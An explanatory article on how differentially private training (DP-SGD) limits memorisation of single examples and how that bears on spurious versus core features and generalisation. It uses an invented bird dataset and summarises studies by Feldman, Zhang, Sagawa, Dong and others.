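# Does privacy-preserving training change what a model learns? Memorisation, spurious features and causal generalisation

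## Private training, memorisation, and spurious and causal features

Differentially private training methods limit how much any single training example can affect the finished machine-learning model. Organisations use them to keep models trained on sensitive data, such as hospital records or private messages, from revealing facts about individuals. The limit also affects what a model learns, because a model that can take little from any one example has to get its accuracy from patterns that many examples share. Some of those patterns would hold anywhere, but others are accidents of how the data was collected.

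Most research on this question concerns classifiers, which are models that take an input, such as a photograph, and output a label, such as the kind of bird in it. A feature is any property of the input that the prediction can depend on. Training adjusts the model's parameters in many small steps, each meant to lower the model's error on the training examples. Ordinary training doesn't limit how much one example can contribute to a step.

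### Differential privacy

Google PAIR's *Can a Model Be Differentially Private and Fair?*, an interactive article from January 2022, uses coloured dots to show the problem. Two simple models learn to separate red dots from blue ones, and their training data differ only in the colour of one isolated dot. The models draw very different boundaries near that dot, so anyone who can inspect the model might infer the dot's colour, which would matter if the colour stood for a person's vote.

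Differential privacy rules this out by comparing two runs of the same training algorithm M. Let D be a dataset and D′ the same dataset with one example added or removed. Training is random (in its starting point, in the order of the examples and, for private methods, in noise added on purpose), so each dataset yields a probability distribution over possible models. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

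Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Adding or removing one example changes the probability of any training outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus a small δ. The bound holds in both directions because D and D′ can be swapped.

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, at ε = 1 it is about 2.72, and at ε = 8 it is nearly 3,000, which by itself guarantees very little. The number δ allows for rare failures. *Differential Privacy and Machine Learning* (2014), a survey, points out that an algorithm can have ε = 0 and still breach privacy with high probability if δ is large, so practitioners keep δ tiny. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), which introduced the standard private algorithm DP-SGD, fixed δ at 0.00001 for its image experiments. At each training step, DP-SGD scales down any example's contribution that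 exceeds a threshold and then adds random noise. Each further pass over the data increases ε. In one worked calculation, ε was 1.26 after 100 passes and 2.55 after 400.

Definitions of differential privacy differ slightly between authors. For instance, *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) gives the version with δ = 0, for datasets that differ in one element. Some authors define the basic change as replacing an example, others as adding or removing one. According to the 2014 survey, switching between such conventions only slightly changes the amount of noise needed. The guarantee usually covers one data point, and Google PAIR notes that a person who contributed many may need further protection.

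In a membership inference attack, someone with a record and query access to a model tries to determine whether the model was trained on that record. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, did this by training a second model to detect differences between the target model's predictions on its training inputs and its predictions on other inputs.

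### Memorisation

In everyday speech a model memorises an example when it gets the example right only because it has seen it. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned this into a number. For a training algorithm M, a dataset D and the i-th example, with input xᵢ and label yᵢ, the memorisation score is

mem(M, D, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on D] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ, with h trained on D without example i],

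where h is the finished model and the probabilities run over the randomness of training. The score is how much likelier the model is to predict the example's label correctly when that example was in its training set. Suppose models label an ordinary photograph of a gull correctly 99% of the time with it in the training set and 98% of the time without it. Its score is 0.01. A photograph of a gull half hidden behind a fence might go from 10% to 95%, for a score of 0.85. Feldman proposes to call a label memorised when the score exceeds some fixed constant, such as 0.5.

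High memorisation scores belong mainly to rare examples, which few or no other training examples resemble. These examples form the long tail of the data. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) found that some high-scoring images in standard datasets were atypical pictures, while others were outliers or mislabelled. Memorising the atypical pictures can help a model with similar cases later.

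Computing the score directly is impractical for a large dataset, because each example would need its own set of training runs that leave it out. Feldman and Zhang say a usable estimate for 50,000 examples would take millions of runs. They instead trained a few thousand models, each on a random 70% of the data. Each example was therefore in the training set of some models and missing from others, and the difference between the two groups' accuracy on that example estimates its score. Strictly, this measures memorisation in a somewhat smaller dataset than the full one.

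Feldman shows that the score's average over the training set equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap, which is the difference between a model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on new data from the same source. This is because an example left out of training is new data for the resulting model.

Researchers also use "memorisation" in other senses. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) discusses label memorisation alongside counterfactual memorisation and the exact memorisation of text by language models. The score defined above concerns only labels. A model can memorise that a certain photograph is a gull without storing information that could be used to reconstruct the photograph.

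### Spurious, core and causal features

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when circumstances change. If most waterbirds in a dataset appear against water, the background predicts the label there but fails for photographs of waterbirds on land. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (Zhang, Pang and Mauw, 2025) describes a spurious correlation as one that looks causal but comes from a third variable or from chance.

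A core feature is one whose relation to the label stays the same across the circumstances of interest, so somebody has to decide which changes the model should be robust to. For bird recognition, the bird's shape is the obvious candidate. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) adds the idea of example-specific features, which make memorisation possible. These are details, such as an odd reflection or a particular twig, that have nothing to do with the label but distinguish one photograph from all the others.

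A causal feature is a direct cause of the label in the process that produced the data. A core feature need not be causal. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of handwritten digits. A person intends to write a 7, the intention causes a movement of the hand, and the movement causes the image. The label is the cause and the image is the effect, so the strokes that make a 7 recognisable are core features but do not cause the label. Core features are also effects of the label in the simulations in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020), which fix the label first and then generate the core features from it.

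Other tasks run from cause to effect. Schölkopf and colleagues also discuss using a genomic sequence to predict how a cell splices genetic material, where the sequence is both the model's input and a cause of what it predicts. We can tell the two situations apart by imagining an intervention. Stork numbers and human births are correlated, but importing storks would not raise the birth rate. Likewise, retouching a photograph to give a sparrow webbed feet would not make the sparrow a duck.

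A model that comes to rely on core features has not necessarily found causes, as the bird example shows. In ordinary wildlife photographs, the species arguably affects the background as well as the bird's shape, since ducks live near water. Shape and background are then both effects of the label, but shape is more stable because a duck keeps it when it leaves the pond. If the label only records an annotator's judgement of the picture, shape does become a cause of the label, so whether shape is a cause or an effect depends on how the labels were produced.

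### Two kinds of generalisation

A model generalises in-distribution if it does as well on new data from the same source as on its training data. It generalises under distribution shift if it continues to do well when the source changes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with a toy task, telling stars from moons in images. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. A standard network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy dropped to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned the location and ignored the shape.

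A model can solve the original task using at least three rules: go by shape, go by location, or count white pixels (the moons are smaller). Tests on data from the same source cannot distinguish these rules. The problem also occurs outside toy tasks. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there.

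Relying on a spurious feature can improve a model's predictions as long as the test data come from the same source as the training data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) supports this for a regression setting by proving a trade-off between such reliance and test error. Researchers therefore need a measure other than overall test accuracy, and they usually use worst-group accuracy. They sort the test data into groups by label and spurious feature, compute the accuracy in each group, and report the lowest.

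### Three models of the same birds

In an invented example, a training set holds 1,000 photographs of land birds and water birds. In 950 of them, land birds appear against land and water birds against water. The other 50 are exceptions, in which the background, a spurious feature, points to the wrong label. Training on this set could produce any of three models.

| Model | What it uses | Training photographs | New photographs, same source | New exceptions | Random backgrounds |
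|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Background only | 95% | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| B | Background, plus the 50 memorised exceptions | 100% | 95% | 0% | 50% |
| C | Shape of the bird | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

Model A gets every usual photograph right and every exception wrong. With random backgrounds it gets half the photographs right, because half the birds appear against the expected background. Model B treats new photographs the same way, but it has also memorised the 50 training exceptions by their individual details. Model C misclassifies 3% of birds whatever the background, perhaps because a branch hides the bird's outline.

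B has the lowest training error, so an algorithm that only minimises training error will favour it over C. C is just two points more accurate than A and B on new photographs from the same source, but its worst-group accuracy is 97 points higher. Each of B's 50 exceptions has a memorisation score of about 1, because B labels it correctly only when it is in the training set. The other 950 photographs score about 0. The average is 0.05, which equals the gap between B's 100% accuracy on the training set and its 95% on new photographs. B is also an easy target for membership inference, because any exception it labels correctly must have been in its training set.

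The numbers above are invented, but a real dataset has the same set-up. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto land or water scenes, with 95% of waterbirds on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Ordinary training gave a network with 100% accuracy on the training images. Its test accuracy was 97.3% on average (weighted to match the training mix) and 60.0% on the worst group, which places it somewhere between B and C. When Sagawa and colleagues added a penalty on large parameters, strong enough that the network could no longer fit all the exceptions, average test accuracy fell only slightly, to 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, a clear move towards A. However, the penalty is not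 a privacy method, because it restrains the parameters as a whole and does not limit what each example contributes.

Private training restricts B's kind of memorising. If models trained without a particular exception label it correctly 1% of the time, then at ε = 1 the definition of differential privacy allows models trained with it to do so at most about 2.7% of the time, plus δ. In simulations in *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026), DP-SGD also markedly suppressed the learning of example-specific noise.

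If private training stops B from memorising, the result could look like A or like C. A is plausible because private training tends to reduce accuracy most on rare examples and small groups, as Google PAIR reports, and the 50 exceptions are a small group. C is plausible because exceptions that the model cannot memorise remain as training error. In a simulation by Bayat and colleagues that had no example-specific features, that error moved the model from the spurious feature to the core one.

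## How private training limits the influence of single examples

DP-SGD modifies stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training a neural network. Each training example has a gradient, a list with one number per parameter, which gives the direction that would raise the model's error on that example fastest. Training moves the parameters in the opposite direction. The longer an example's gradient, the more strongly it influences the update. Photographs that the model misclassifies badly usually have longer gradients than those it already labels correctly and confidently.

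### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training averages the gradients of a random batch of examples and takes a step. DP-SGD does the following:

1. Draw a random sample of examples and compute the gradient g of each.
2. Clip each gradient by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length of g and C is a fixed threshold.
3. Sum the clipped gradients and add normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
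4. Divide by the expected sample size and move the parameters against the result, by an amount that the learning rate sets.

If an example's gradient is longer than C, clipping shortens it to C without changing its direction, so no example can add more than a length of C to the sum. Engineers also clip gradients for reasons unrelated to privacy, but *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* points out that clipping after averaging is usually enough for those purposes. Clipping the average limits the length of the batch's gradient but not how much of it comes from one example.

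DP-SGD adds noise at each training step rather than to the finished parameters because nobody has a useful bound on how far one example can move the parameters of a deep network over a whole training run. Noise large enough for the worst case would ruin the model. In a single step, one example's contribution is at most the clipping threshold C.

Suppose that one training step uses all 1,000 photographs in the invented bird dataset, the 950 usual ones and the 50 exceptions. With C = 1 and σ = 2, the noise on the summed gradient has standard deviation 2 in any given direction. The model currently relies on the background and gets the exceptions wrong. Each exception has a gradient of length 5, and all 50 gradients push the model in the same direction, towards relying less on the background. Their sum has length 250 before clipping and 50 after it.

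The usual photographs pull the other way, towards using the background, because it helps the model label them. The model already labels them correctly, so we can assume each has a gradient of length 0.1, which clipping leaves unchanged. Together, these gradients add up to 95.

| | Before clipping | After clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 50 exceptions, away from the background | 250 | 50 |
| 950 usual photographs, towards the background | 95 | 95 |
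| Net pull | 155 away from it | 45 towards it |

Clipping has reversed the direction of the step, but it does not always do so. If the usual photographs had gradients of length 0.03, their combined pull would be only 28.5, and the exceptions would still determine the direction. However, clipping always shrinks the largest gradients most, and in this case those come from the exceptions.

The noise hardly affects which pull is stronger, since its standard deviation of 2 is small compared with pulls of 50 and 95. It can still harm the model in other ways, because in a network with a million parameters the whole noise vector has a length of about 2,000, nearly all of it in directions unrelated to the background.

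### One example against the noise

A single clipped exception pulls with a length of 1 against noise of 2. Over many steps the comparison changes. Suppose the example's gradient points the same way at every step and always has at least length C. After T steps on the full dataset its pull adds up to TC. The noise is drawn afresh each time and partly cancels, so its standard deviation along that direction grows only to σC√T. The ratio of pull to noise is

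TC / (σC√T) = √T/σ.

The pull of k aligned examples is k times that of one example and the noise is the same, so the ratio of pull to noise is k√T/σ. The threshold C cancels in both this ratio and the ratio for a single example.

The privacy budget fixes √T/σ, the same ratio as above. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) defines a version of the guarantee through a guessing game in which an attacker sees the output of training and has to decide whether Alice's record was in the data. The guarantee has strength μ if this is at least as hard as deciding whether a single number was drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 or one with mean μ, both with standard deviation 1. The paper's results on adding normal noise and on repeating private steps together give μ = √T/σ for T full-batch steps, when the datasets differ by one added or removed example. Taking four times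 as many steps on the same budget therefore requires doubling σ.

Dong and colleagues call μ = 0.5 reasonably private, μ = 1 borderline, and μ = 3 basically non-private. At μ = 3, an attacker can hold both error rates (missing Alice when she is in the data, and detecting her when she is not) to about 7%. At μ = 0.5, the attacker can only hold them to about 40%, which is not much better than a coin toss. Under their conversion formula, μ = 0.5 corresponds to about ε = 2 when δ is 0.00001.

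They also prove that a guarantee of μ for one person becomes kμ for a group of k, which matches the ratio for k aligned examples. A run of 100 full-batch steps with C = 1 needs σ = 20 to achieve μ = 0.5. Over the whole run, one example can contribute at most 100, while the summed noise has a standard deviation of 200. The 50 exceptions can together contribute up to 5,000 against the same noise, which gives μ = 25. Six aligned examples are enough to reach μ = 3, which Dong and colleagues call basically non-private.

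In practice DP-SGD uses a random sample at each step. If each example has a chance r of being in the sample, it takes part in about rT steps, and the ratio becomes roughly r√T/σ. The exact accounting is more complicated, but *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* proves that for a given ε and δ it is enough for σ to grow in proportion to r√T, which keeps this ratio constant. Its run with ε = 1.26 after 100 passes used r = 0.01, T = 10,000 and σ = 4, so the ratio was 0.25.

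The influence of the 50 exceptions therefore depends heavily on whether their gradients are aligned. The background misleads on all of them, but each also has details of its own, such as a particular twig, and no other photograph adds to the gradient component along those details. A model that memorises the exceptions one by one (Model B of the bird example) has to learn 50 separate directions, each with a ratio of at most √T/σ. Learning not to rely on the background takes one shared direction, where the ratio can be 50 times as high.

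### The bound on the memorisation score

The argument so far concerned DP-SGD and gradients that stay aligned. The definition of differential privacy also gives a limit that holds for any private algorithm and any example. Write the memorisation score as m = p₁ − p₀, where p₁ is the chance of a correct label with the example in the training set and p₀ the chance without it. With δ = 0, the definition applied to the outcome "correct" gives

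p₁ ≤ e^ε · p₀,

and applied to the outcome "wrong", with the two datasets swapped, it gives

1 − p₀ ≤ e^ε · (1 − p₁).

Adding the two lines gives 1 + m ≤ e^ε(1 − m), and therefore

m ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1).

The limit on a single example's influence is about 0.05 at ε = 0.1 and 0.46 at ε = 1. At ε = 8, a common choice in practice, it is about 0.999, which excludes almost nothing. For δ = 0, no example can pass Feldman's suggested cut-off of 0.5 unless ε is at least 1.1, where e^ε reaches 3.

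*What You See is What You Get* (Kulynych, Yang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general bound of (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1) on the change in the probability of any outcome. It also constructs an algorithm that reaches this bound, so the bound cannot be tightened without further assumptions about the algorithm. The simpler bound e^ε − 1 + δ, which follows directly from the definition, exceeds 1 once ε passes 0.7 and then no longer limits the change, since a probability cannot change by more than 1.

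The true limit for a given example can be much lower than the one the formula gives. At ε = 1, the score can reach 0.46 only when p₀ is 27% and p₁ is 73%. For an exception with p₀ = 1%, p₁ can be at most 2.7%, as noted earlier, so the score cannot exceed 0.017. At small ε, the bound is therefore most restrictive for examples that a model would otherwise get confidently wrong, such as exceptions to a strong spurious feature.

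### Patterns carried by many examples

If k examples are removed from the dataset one at a time, each removal changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, so removing all k changes it by at most a factor of e^(kε). This property is called group privacy. A pattern that k examples carry is therefore protected only at kε, and the bound on the change in any probability becomes (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^(kε) + 1). The table gives this bound for the bird dataset, with δ = 0.

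| ε | One photograph | All 50 exceptions | All 950 usual photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 0.44 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.24 | over 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.987 | over 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.46 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |
| 8 | 0.999 | over 0.999 | over 0.999 |

At ε = 0.1 a single exception can hardly affect the model, while the 50 exceptions together are almost unrestricted and the 950 usual photographs entirely so. (Multiplying ε by k overstates the case slightly. The sharper analysis by Dong and colleagues brings the figure for the 50 exceptions down to about 0.92.)

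The guarantee limits the exceptions as a group only at much smaller budgets. At ε = 0.01, the exceptions together can change any probability by at most 0.24, but the model can still learn from the usual photographs that water means waterbird. A budget in this range would favour the background simply because more photographs support it.

The limit on a group's influence depends on the number of examples in the group, not on their share of the data. A dataset of 100,000 photographs with the same proportions would contain 5,000 exceptions, and at ε = 0.01 their influence would be as unrestricted as that of the usual photographs in the smaller dataset. These limits are only upper bounds, and a group's actual influence on a private model can be far below them, for example because clipping has reduced it or because the noise has degraded the whole model.

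In all of these formulas, differential privacy limits a pattern's influence by how many examples carry it, regardless of the pattern's content or whether it is causal. Suppose three patients in a medical dataset have a rare mutation that causes their disease, and three others have the same typing error in their records. A private algorithm protects both patterns at 3ε. Similarly, if 950 scans carry a hospital's metal token, the guarantee allows the model to use the token as much as a real sign of pneumonia that appears in the same number of scans.

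### From privacy to in-distribution generalisation

One general consequence of limiting the influence of single examples is that private models generalise in-distribution. Earlier researchers knew as folklore that a private learning algorithm is stable, meaning that its output changes little when one training example changes. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) established a strong form of the generalisation result by showing that privacy protects against overfitting even when an analyst uses earlier results to choose the next test on the same data, a practice that invalidates ordinary significance levels.

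The proof for a single training run is short, and the version by Kulynych and colleagues goes roughly like this. We draw a training set of photographs and one spare photograph, all independently from the same source, and call one of the training photographs z and the spare one z′.

1. Train a model and test it on z. On average this gives the training accuracy.
2. Put z′ in the place of z, train again, and test the new model on z. Only one training example has changed, so the chance of a correct label has changed by at most (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).
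3. In this second run z is a photograph that the model has never seen. Since z and z′ came from the same source, we can exchange their names without changing any average. The accuracy in step 2 is therefore the accuracy on new photographs.

The expected gap between training and test accuracy is therefore no larger than the bound. Kulynych and colleagues count replacing an example as one change. If a guarantee covers only adding or removing an example, a replacement counts as two changes, so ε becomes 2ε in this argument. Comparing the dataset with and without z avoids the doubling, because the average memorisation score equals the generalisation gap and every score is within the bound.

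The result has limits even on data from the same source. At ε = 0.1 it keeps the expected gap to about 5 percentage points, but at ε = 1 it allows 46. Collecting more data does not improve these figures if ε stays the same. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) reaches the same conclusion by a different method. With δ = 0, its simple bound guarantees generalisation only if ε falls as the dataset grows. According to *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure Inequalities* (2026), such bounds are straightforward to obtain when δ = 0 and harder when δ is positive.

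The guarantee above is also an average over training runs. Kulynych and colleagues describe an artificial algorithm for two-class problems that is useless even though its expected gap is zero. Half the time it outputs a classifier that gets every training example right, and half the time one that gets every one wrong, while its test accuracy is always close to 50%. This does not seem to be a serious problem for DP-SGD, because differential privacy also implies a version of the theorem that holds with high probability, provided the dataset has at least on the order of log(1/δ)/ε² examples.

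The theorem covers more than overall accuracy, because its argument works for any bounded quantity computed from a model and an example. In particular, Kulynych and colleagues show that a private model's expected accuracy on a small subgroup is similar on training and test data. In the bird example, this rules out Model B at small ε, because B labels all 50 training exceptions correctly and all new exceptions wrongly. With δ = 0, ε must be at least 5.3 for any memorisation score to reach 0.99. The theorem allows both Model A, which uses the background and mislabels exceptions in training and test data, and Model C, which uses shape and labels nearly all of them correctly in both. Checking a private model's accuracy on the training exceptions should show which of the two it is.

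Step 3 of the proof, which swaps the names z and z′, is valid only if the test data come from the same source as the training data. If z′ came from a source with random backgrounds, the swap would change the average and the conclusion would not follow. No other proof can remove this assumption, as an algorithm that ignores its training data and always outputs Model A shows. This algorithm is perfectly private (ε = 0, δ = 0) and has no generalisation gap on data from the original source, but its accuracy still drops from 95% to 50% when the backgrounds become random.

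### The same budget, different memorisation

The bounds hold for the worst case, and at the privacy budgets people use for large models, they allow a wide range of influence for a single example. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Privacy Variance*, measured how much of that range real models cover. They fine-tuned existing language models, continuing their training on new texts with DP-SGD and a close variant. They varied the batch size, number of steps and learning rate, adjusting the noise each time to keep the privacy guarantee the same. They kept only models that achieved at least 90% of the best improvement in predicting held-out text.

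One set of experiments fine-tuned Llama-2 models on profiles of invented authors and tested whether they could name the genre each of 52 authors wrote in. The 7-billion-parameter model was right for 13.5% of them before fine-tuning and for all of them after fine-tuning without privacy. With three paraphrases added to every record, some private models at ε = 8 scored above 80%, while others with the same ε learned little about the genres. This spread grew with ε, with dataset size and, in parallel experiments with GPT-2 models on emails from the Enron Corporation, with model size.

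At the same ε, more steps, larger batches and higher learning rates were all associated with more memorisation. The learning rate had the strongest association, which is a little surprising because it isn't used to compute ε. It scales the sum of the clipped gradients and the noise. Practitioners often raise these settings to improve accuracy at a fixed ε, so they may also be increasing memorisation. When total computation was held constant, larger batches and fewer steps led to less memorisation.

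Hu and colleagues could not fully explain the variation. The real privacy loss of the finished models may differ, since the calculated ε is only an upper limit. To test this, they planted artificial examples in the training data and estimated the privacy loss from how well the models' errors revealed those examples. The estimates varied between settings but correlated only weakly with the memorisation scores (−0.13). The method may be too weak to detect the real differences. The variation might also arise because a single pair (ε, δ) is one point on a curve of guarantees that the same algorithm satisfies, so two training runs can share that point and differ elsewhere on the curve.

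Memorisation in these results means reproducing a piece of text or a fact, not the label memorisation that the bound above concerns. Group privacy also affects how to read the results, because every secret in the study appeared in more than one training example. The 13 email secrets, mostly names and contact details, each occurred in between 24 and 925 of the 33,508 training emails. An author's genre appeared in 3.65 of that author's records on average, before paraphrasing increased the number. Even four examples at ε = 8 give a group budget of 32, which guarantees practically no protection, so the models that revealed most of the genres did not violate their guarantee. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch between a per-example guarantee and repeated secrets, and argue that it matters less for a study of variation than for one of whether a given ε is safe. That seems fair, but their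 experiments show how loosely ε controls the learning of repeated facts, and provide less evidence about facts that occur in a single example.

### The same model, different budgets for each example

The guarantee is also calculated as if every example's gradient had the full length C at every step that includes it, but many gradients are shorter. Once the model has learned an easy photograph, the photograph's gradient may shrink far below the threshold, and the noise then hides its influence better than the official ε implies. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) computes a separate ε for each example from its gradient lengths in the actual training run.

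Their main test case was CIFAR-10, a dataset of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The ordinary guarantee was about ε = 7.8. The individual values ranged from 1.0 to that maximum and averaged 5.9, and about 35% of the photographs reached the maximum. On MNIST, a much easier dataset of handwritten digits, only about 3% did. Examples on which the model still made large errors at the end of training had the highest values. The correlation between an example's ε and the logarithm of its final training error was above 0.9 on every dataset.

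Privacy also differed between classes. The average ε was 44.2% higher for the cat class, where the model was least accurate, than for the automobile class, where it was most accurate. When Yu and colleagues trained models to predict gender from photographs of faces, the average ε was 35.1% higher for the racial group with the lowest accuracy than for the group with the highest. Groups that lose accuracy under private training can therefore have weaker privacy too. Giving such groups more weight, the usual remedy, would widen the difference in privacy because it lets their examples influence the model more.

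An individual ε is an upper limit on an example's influence, so a high value does not show that the model has memorised the example. An example that the model never learns keeps producing a large gradient and uses its full privacy budget, even though the model never labels it correctly. In the bird dataset, this would probably happen with the exceptions for as long as the model relies on the background. Their gradients would keep reaching the clipping threshold, while each usual photograph would have a much smaller gradient and a much lower individual ε. The background would still have the support of 950 photographs.

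## Why memorising rare examples helps accuracy, and what private models lose

Feldman argues that limiting the influence of single examples can greatly reduce accuracy, because a large part of many datasets consists of kinds of example that appear in the training set only once or a few times, so models can't learn everything useful from patterns that many examples share.

### Why a model needs its rare examples

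Feldman treats a dataset as a mixture of subpopulations, which are groups of similar examples that share a label. In bird photographs, one subpopulation might be gulls in flight seen from below, and another might be herons standing in reeds. A few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, but before training the learner doesn't know which are which. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Some subpopulations contribute exactly one example to the training set, a singleton.
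2. No other training example resembles a singleton, so the learner can't work out its label from the rest of the data. To fit it, the learner has to memorise the label.
3. Some singletons come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of all data, where n is the size of the training set. New examples from these will turn up fairly often, and a learner that has memorised the singleton can label them correctly. Other singletons come from subpopulations so rare that the learner will probably never meet them again, and memorising those is useless.
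4. A learner that has seen one example of each can't tell the useful singletons from the useless ones. To get the benefit of the first sort, it has to memorise both.

Here is an invented case with 1,000 training photographs and ten equally likely labels. Common subpopulations make up 70% of the data, and the remaining 30% is as follows.

| | Uncommon | Very rare |
|---|---|---|
| Number of subpopulations | 200 | 10,000 |
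| Frequency of each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Share of all data | 20% | 10% |
| Expected number seen exactly once | 74 | 99 |
| Share of new data from those seen once | 7.4% | 0.1% |

A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n examples with probability nα(1 − α)^(n−1). This is about 0.37 for an uncommon subpopulation and 0.01 for a very rare one, which gives the 74 uncommon and 99 very rare singletons. About 7.5% of new photographs resemble one of these 173. A learner that memorises all the singletons can get these photographs right. One that memorises none has to guess and gets only a tenth of them right, so its error on new data is 6.7 percentage points higher. Nearly all of that loss comes from the 74 uncommon singletons, but a learner can't tell them from the other 99 using the training set.

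Feldman's theorem gives the general version. For any learning algorithm,

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ · (expected number of singletons the model gets wrong),

where

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

and the averages run over the possible frequencies α of a subpopulation. The quantity τ₁ is the frequency we should expect a subpopulation to have once we know that it appeared exactly once. In the invented case it is about 0.43/n, so each singleton that the model fails to fit adds about 0.04 percentage points to its error. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations seen twice, three times and so on. The lowest achievable error is that of the best learner with the same data, which can be well above zero because some subpopulations never appear in training at all.

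Feldman also calculates the loss of accuracy under Zipf's law, where the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are singletons and τ₁ is about 0.47/n. In a problem with ten balanced classes, a learner that doesn't fit the singletons has an error about 7 percentage points above the optimum of about 15%.

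### What the theorem assumes

The result depends on how much of the data comes from subpopulations with frequencies around 1/n. If we remove the 200 uncommon subpopulations from the invented case and give their share to the common ones, the training set still contains 99 singletons, but ignoring them lowers accuracy by only about 0.1 points. A dataset can therefore contain many singletons even when memorising them would barely improve accuracy. Feldman also proves this, and relies on other researchers' counts of objects and poses in image datasets to claim that real data have a long tail in which ignoring singletons lowers accuracy substantially.

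The labels must also be hard to predict from other subpopulations. If a model can recognise a gull from below after seeing many gulls in other positions, it doesn't need the one training photograph taken from below. The difficulty can come from the problem itself or from the learner's limits, since a simple rule doesn't help if the training algorithm can't find it.

For photographs, Feldman's argument needs a further assumption, because no new photograph is identical to an old one. The assumption is that fitting a training photograph also changes the model's predictions on the rest of its subpopulation. This holds for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each new example the label of the most similar training example, if the subpopulations are well separated. Feldman proves that it also holds for certain linear classifiers and considers it likely for neural networks. The weaker this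 effect, the less accuracy a model loses by not fitting a singleton.

Even when some labels are wrong, a learner does best by memorising the labels of all singletons, including the wrong ones, as long as a singleton's given label is still the most likely one. When a mislabelled photograph belongs to a common subpopulation, the learner can infer the right label from the other examples, and memorising the wrong one can reduce accuracy.

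### The cost of a privacy guarantee

Differential privacy limits how well a model can fit a singleton. In the invented case, a model trained without a given singleton labels it correctly 10% of the time. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, a model trained with it can do so at most 27% of the time. The private model's error is therefore at least 5.4 percentage points above the optimum, and a better training algorithm cannot remove that loss without more data or a larger privacy budget. But at ε = 8, the guarantee allows the model to fit the singleton more than 99.9% of the time, and the theorem implies almost no loss. A 2026 theorem on long-tailed data applies specifically to DP-SGD, which can lose more accuracy than the guarantee requires.

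Limiting memorisation can reduce accuracy more for some groups than for others. Feldman considers a ten-class problem with 5,000 subpopulations that follow Zipf's law, and a learner whose memorisation scores are capped at 0.5. The cap adds as much error as label privacy at about ε = 1.8. With 50,000 examples, it adds about 1.5 points to an optimal error of 1.8%. With 10,000 examples, it adds about 3.5 points to an optimal error of 11.3%. If a dataset combines two groups of these sizes, the smaller one loses more than twice as much accuracy. A group can also lose more because it is more varied. With 50,000 examples but 25,000 subpopulations, the cap adds about 3.1 points.

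### Testing the theory on real images

Feldman and Zhang looked for these effects in three image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger photograph collection). They estimated memorisation scores as described earlier, training 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of the others. They used the same models to estimate the influence of each training example on each test example, which is how much more likely a model is to label the test example correctly when the training example was in its training set. An example's memorisation score is therefore its influence on itself.

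About 32% of ImageNet's training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by about 2.6. The gap is only 0.8 points partly because a random third of the training set also contains about a third of the memorised images. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most randomly chosen images are easy ones that add nothing to accuracy.

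The theory also predicts that individual training examples help with particular test examples. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and an influence of at least 0.15 on the test image. In ImageNet they found 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images (2.92% of the test set). For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an influence that large. This fits the account of subpopulations with only one example in the training set.

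In CIFAR-100 they found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, then retrained the network without the training images from these pairs, which made up at most 1,015 of the 50,000 training images. Average test accuracy dropped from 76.06% to 73.52%. Accuracy on the 888 test images dropped from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

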